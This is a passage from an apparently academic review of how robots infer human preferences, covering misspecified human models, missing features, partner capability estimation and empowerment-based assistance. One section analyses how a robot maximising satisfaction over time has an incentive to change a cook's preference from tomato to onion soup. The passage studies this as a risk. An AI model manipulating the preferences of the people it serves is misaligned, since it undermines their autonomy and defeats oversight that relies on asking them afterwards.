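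The bound depends heavily on the size of $c$. When a Boltzmann chooser picks between two options and $\theta$ is the difference in their value, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of picking the first. For someone who fetches tomatoes 73 per cent of the time, the curvature is about 0.20, and with a model error of 0.01 the bound allows a typical error in $\theta$ of about 0.3. For someone who fetches them 99 per cent of the time, the curvature is about 0.01, and the same model error allows a typical error of about 1.4. So the choices of very consistent people show clearly which option they prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it.

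The condition can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. As printed, the condition also fails in any state where the preference doesn't affect the choice, such as an empty corridor, because the curve is flat there. The proof seems to need the curvature only on average over the data, so a few such states should do little harm.

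Short-sightedness is a more natural error than a bias hidden in a tiny interval. Suppose a reward of 1 is two steps away and a reward of 3 is ten steps away. A person with a discount factor of 0.8 values them at 0.64 and 0.32 and chooses the near one. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 would expect this choice only if the distant reward were worth less than about 1.2, so it greatly underestimates how much the person wants that reward. Hong and colleagues prove that the model's error shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but the guarantee is very loose and can rule out almost nothing. For example, with five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9, it allows a divergence of 50.

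Their experiments are more informative than these bounds. In three grids, simulated people could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal whose value the robot had to infer. Some were short-sighted, and others underestimated the 30 per cent chance of moving in the wrong direction. In a spacecraft-landing game, the robot had to infer the landing pad's position from the actions of pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning. In every case, a small error in the robot's model of the human led to a small error in the inferred reward.

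The researchers then collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these people and gave the robot a series of human models, from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. The robot's estimate of the landing pad's position improved as the model became more realistic. This is good evidence that making a model more realistic helps, but the researchers tested only one series of models and the robot had only one number to infer, so the result doesn't show that every small error is harmless.

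### Which errors a robot can tolerate

Skalse and Abate ask which errors in a model of human behaviour are harmless. They call a model robust to an error if a robot that relies on it still learns a reward function equivalent to the true one, for example one that ranks all policies the same way. Assuming unlimited data, they prove that an error is harmless exactly when the real person acts as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward function.

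For example, a robot that assumes the wrong value of the rationality parameter $\beta$ gets only the scale of the rewards wrong, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. This is compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating $\beta$ did a lot of harm, because a robot with little data, or one that keeps its weights at a fixed size, can't correct for the error by rescaling the rewards. If $\beta$ varies, the error matters even with unlimited data. A cook who is careful with knives and careless with bowls will appear to care more about knives to a robot that assumes a single $\beta$. The short-sighted person above presents a similar problem, because they act like a far-sighted person who really does want the distant reward less.

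A later paper by Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, works out how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the reward exceeds a given threshold. They conclude that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. Hong and colleagues reach a seemingly contradictory result under different assumptions, which rule out ambiguous rewards and sudden changes in behaviour. Skalse and Abate's framework in the earlier paper allows the reward to assign any value to any transition, which leaves far more room for error than a short list of weights does.

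Neither theory shows how wrong the usual assumptions are about actual people. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared robots that knew their simulated human's bias with robots that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. In random decision problems and a driving task, the wrong assumption did far more damage than the biases themselves. Hong and colleagues cite this work as showing that a robot that knows the type of irrationality can sometimes learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. The best response to wrong models is therefore to improve them with data about people, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for their building assistant. The models should also include outside influences such as trust, because a robot that ignored trust in the threat-search task would mistake obedience for agreement.

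### A feature the robot lacks

A robot with a perfect model of how people choose can still fail if it doesn't know which features their choices depend on. Mehta and Losey tested this in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. A robot arm moved over a table, and 500 simulated people each gave different weights to its distance from a bowl, its distance from a ball and its height. Each person gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which of two movements they preferred. The robot used an existing method, DemPref, which learns a weight for each feature it is given.

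With all three features on the list, DemPref did better than the researchers' own method, which uses a neural network to learn a reward directly from the robot's state. The researchers then removed each feature in turn and averaged the results. DemPref now got worse as people answered more questions, because it treated every answer as information about the two remaining features. By the end, the neural network did significantly better. With 500 simulated people, even a small difference would be significant, but the decline with additional answers is a clear sign of a problem.

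Suppose a teammate cares only about keeping the arm away from the ball, which isn't on the robot's list of possible preferences. In eight questions out of ten, the movement further from the ball is also the higher one. The robot considers two possibilities: the teammate likes height and picks the higher movement 73 per cent of the time, or dislikes it and does so 27 per cent of the time. After five answers, four of them for the higher movement, the robot is 95 per cent sure that the teammate likes height. After ten answers, eight of them for the higher movement, it is 99.8 per cent sure, although the teammate doesn't care about height.

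In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues propose that the robot estimate how well its known features explain the person's input by inferring $\beta$ together with the weights. If no weights explain a push or demonstration well, the estimate of $\beta$ falls. With $\beta$ near zero, the input is about equally likely under all weights, so the robot's belief about them hardly changes. Merker and colleagues mention this approach among methods that flag input the robot can't explain.

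The remedy works only if the input looks odd to the robot. Suppose the robot in the calculation also considers that the teammate may be answering at random with respect to height, and initially treats this as just as likely as a height preference with a $\beta$ of 1. If the teammate chooses the higher movement in five of the ten questions, the robot judges random answers about three times as likely as a height preference and learns little, as it should. If the teammate chooses it in eight, the robot judges a height preference about three times as likely as random answers. A missing feature that tends to vary with a known one therefore escapes detection. Even when the robot notices that it can't explain a push, it only avoids learning the wrong preference. To learn the right one, it still has to ask the person what they meant or learn a new feature.

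A robot can learn without a feature list, as Mehta and Losey's network does, but it can then do worse than a robot given the right list. They taught a robot arm to move close to a table, avoid a laptop or keep a cup upright, using a demonstration and 19 corrections. With complete lists, the two feature-based methods did as well as the network or better. With one feature missing, the network did better than both methods in the laptop and cup tasks, but its lead over one of them in the table task was not significant.

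### Can't or won't

Mehta and Losey describe a person who wants to teach a robot to move something across a table but can't reach the far side. Every demonstration stops short, and the robot may conclude that the person wants it to stop there. Mehta and Losey suggest that the robot compare different kinds of feedback, since the person can still say which of two complete movements they prefer.

When a teammate never does part of a shared task, their behaviour alone doesn't show whether they are unwilling or unable to do it. A person who leaves every heavy box to the robot may dislike lifting or have a bad back. In both cases the robot should usually carry the boxes. But if the robot is busy and a box is blocking the door, a plan that relies on the person to move it can work if they only dislike lifting, but will fail if they have a bad back.

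*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a partner by a list of capabilities, each either present or absent. An action that requires a missing capability leaves the world unchanged. The paper's method, CE-CM, starts with a completed task, draws 500 possible lists, plans how the team would do the task under each one, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. If only six of 40 remaining lists include the ability to lift boxes, the estimated probability that the partner can lift them is 15 per cent, and the robot plans as if the partner can't. The robot can use this estimate in a new task, whereas preferences often apply only to the task in which the robot learned them.

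In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the robot's estimates of what its partner could do were almost perfect after five tasks. The share of its actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75 per cent to below 30 per cent with a fairly able partner, and to below 5 per cent with a less able one. In a version of Overcooked with ten capabilities, the robot assigned its partner fewer impossible actions, but two of the three types of partner corrected it about as often as before. Many ways of making a dish were equally good, so the robot couldn't predict which one its partner would choose from the partner's capabilities alone.

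This problem was worse with real people. Fifteen participants played 225 games of Overcooked in which the screen listed the actions they weren't allowed to take. CE-CM compared their behaviour with one plan for each list of capabilities, and people rarely followed that plan. A second version used up to 50 plans and cut the average error for the three types of partner from 0.49, 0.75 and 0.46 to 0.29, 0.39 and 0.27. But two of the types lacked three of the ten capabilities, so if the error is the share of capabilities that the robot got wrong, a robot that assumed these partners could do everything would have had an error of 0.30 without learning anything.

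CE-CM also can't distinguish inability from unwillingness, because it assumes that both partners already know the reward function, including any preferences about who does what. The methods in earlier sections usually assume that the person could have acted differently, and infer the preference from what they did. If someone never lifts a box, CE-CM would infer that they can't, while those methods would usually infer that they prefer not to. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest modelling capabilities and preferences jointly in future work.

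In principle, the robot can tell inability from dislike by watching what the teammate does when more is at stake, though asking would be quicker. Suppose a teammate either can't lift boxes or dislikes it by one unit of reward, and a box blocks a door, so that moving it is worth three units. A teammate who only dislikes lifting, modelled as a Boltzmann chooser with a $\beta$ of 1, would move the box 88 per cent of the time. If the teammate leaves it there, the odds of inability over dislike rise about eightfold.

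### When the robot changes the preference

So far the preference has been hidden but has stayed put. People also acquire tastes and habits from those they work with, including robots. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, represent this by making the preference part of what the robot's actions can alter. The transition rule becomes

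$$T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$$

where $\theta$ is the person's preference before the robot's action $a$ and $\theta'$ is the preference after it. A robot that maximises the person's satisfaction over time may now find that the easiest way is to change what satisfies them.

Suppose a cook who prefers tomato soup works ten rounds with a robot. Tomato soup is slow to make and gives the cook 0.6 per round. Onion soup is quick but gives a tomato lover only 0.2. After three rounds of onion soup, however, the cook gets used to it and values it at 1 per round. Whether the robot should switch to onions depends on which preference counts:

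| Preference used to judge the whole shift | Tomato soup throughout | Onion soup throughout |
|---|---|---|
| The one the cook has at each moment | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| The one the cook had at the start | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| The one the cook has at the end | 6.0 | 10.0 |

Two of the three standards favour changing the cook's preference. Asking the cook afterwards wouldn't expose the problem, because by then the cook likes onion soup and approves. A robot that assumed the preference was fixed might conclude that the cook had always liked onions.

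Judging by the starting preference removes the incentive to convert people, but it holds them to opinions they may have good reason to change. If the cook avoided onions only because they had never tasted a good onion soup, a robot that followed the original preference would keep serving tomato. The robot could instead act only when the action is acceptable under every preference the person might come to hold. That guards against manipulation, but when those preferences conflict, there may be no acceptable action. Another option is to plan only one round ahead. The robot compares 0.6 with 0.2 and makes tomato soup, because its plan leaves out the later benefit of converting the cook. But it gives up useful long-term planning, and it may still change the cook's taste by accident.

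Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the robot should aim for when preferences can change. They find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their result shows that the obvious definitions conflict with common judgements about manipulation and personal growth, but it doesn't rule out an acceptable one. Better inference won't settle this dispute over values, because even a perfect estimate of the cook's taste in every round wouldn't determine which taste the robot should serve.

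Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that one sign of manipulation is that the robot pushes someone into situations where they act badly by their own reward function. This test assumes that the person has a single, stable reward function, but Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values shift even with the order of the questions. So a robot that asks its teammate which preference should count may influence the answer by how it asks.

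### Helping without knowing the goal

A robot could avoid much of this difficulty by helping people get whatever they want, without working out what that is. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train an assistant to increase the human's influence over what happens. This influence is called *empowerment*, and one way to measure it is by the information that future states carry about the human's action:

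$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = H(a^H \mid s) - H(a^H \mid s, s^+)$$

Here $s^+$ is a future state and $H$ is entropy. If the outcome reveals which action the human took, the action made a difference.

A person on a grid has boxes on all four sides and is equally likely to try each direction. Whichever they try, they stay where they are, so their influence is zero. If the robot removes one box, their influence rises to 0.81 bits. Removing two raises it to 1.5 bits, and removing all four raises it to 2 bits. The robot therefore has a reason to remove boxes even without knowing where the person wants to go.

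Calculating the human's influence exactly is impractical in large environments, so Myers and colleagues train a network to tell states that followed a human action from states picked at random, and use what it learns to estimate that influence. In simulation, their assistant did better than earlier empowerment methods at clearing obstacles. The approach also worked in Overcooked, where those methods had trouble scaling. This is evidence that a robot can be useful without a model of its partner's reward, at least where the partner mainly needs obstacles out of the way or ingredients within reach.

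Empowerment measures how many outcomes a person can bring about, not how much they care about them. Opening a broom cupboard can raise it as much as opening the front door. In the kitchen, the robot could put both onions and tomatoes within the cook's reach, which suits either taste. But if the robot has to add an ingredient itself, it has little reason based on empowerment to choose the one the cook likes. It may even have a reason not to finish the soup, because the cook would then lose control over the outcome.

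Influence also depends on how the person behaves. The information in the formula can't exceed the entropy of the person's actions, so a cook who always fetches tomatoes has no measurable influence, however helpful the robot is. The robot has to consider the different things people might want in that situation, which reintroduces an assumption about human preferences, though a much weaker one. The robot must also be able to observe the person's actions.

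The approach still requires deciding whose wishes count. If two people share a kitchen with one stove, a robot that gives one of them full control of the stove takes that control away from the other.
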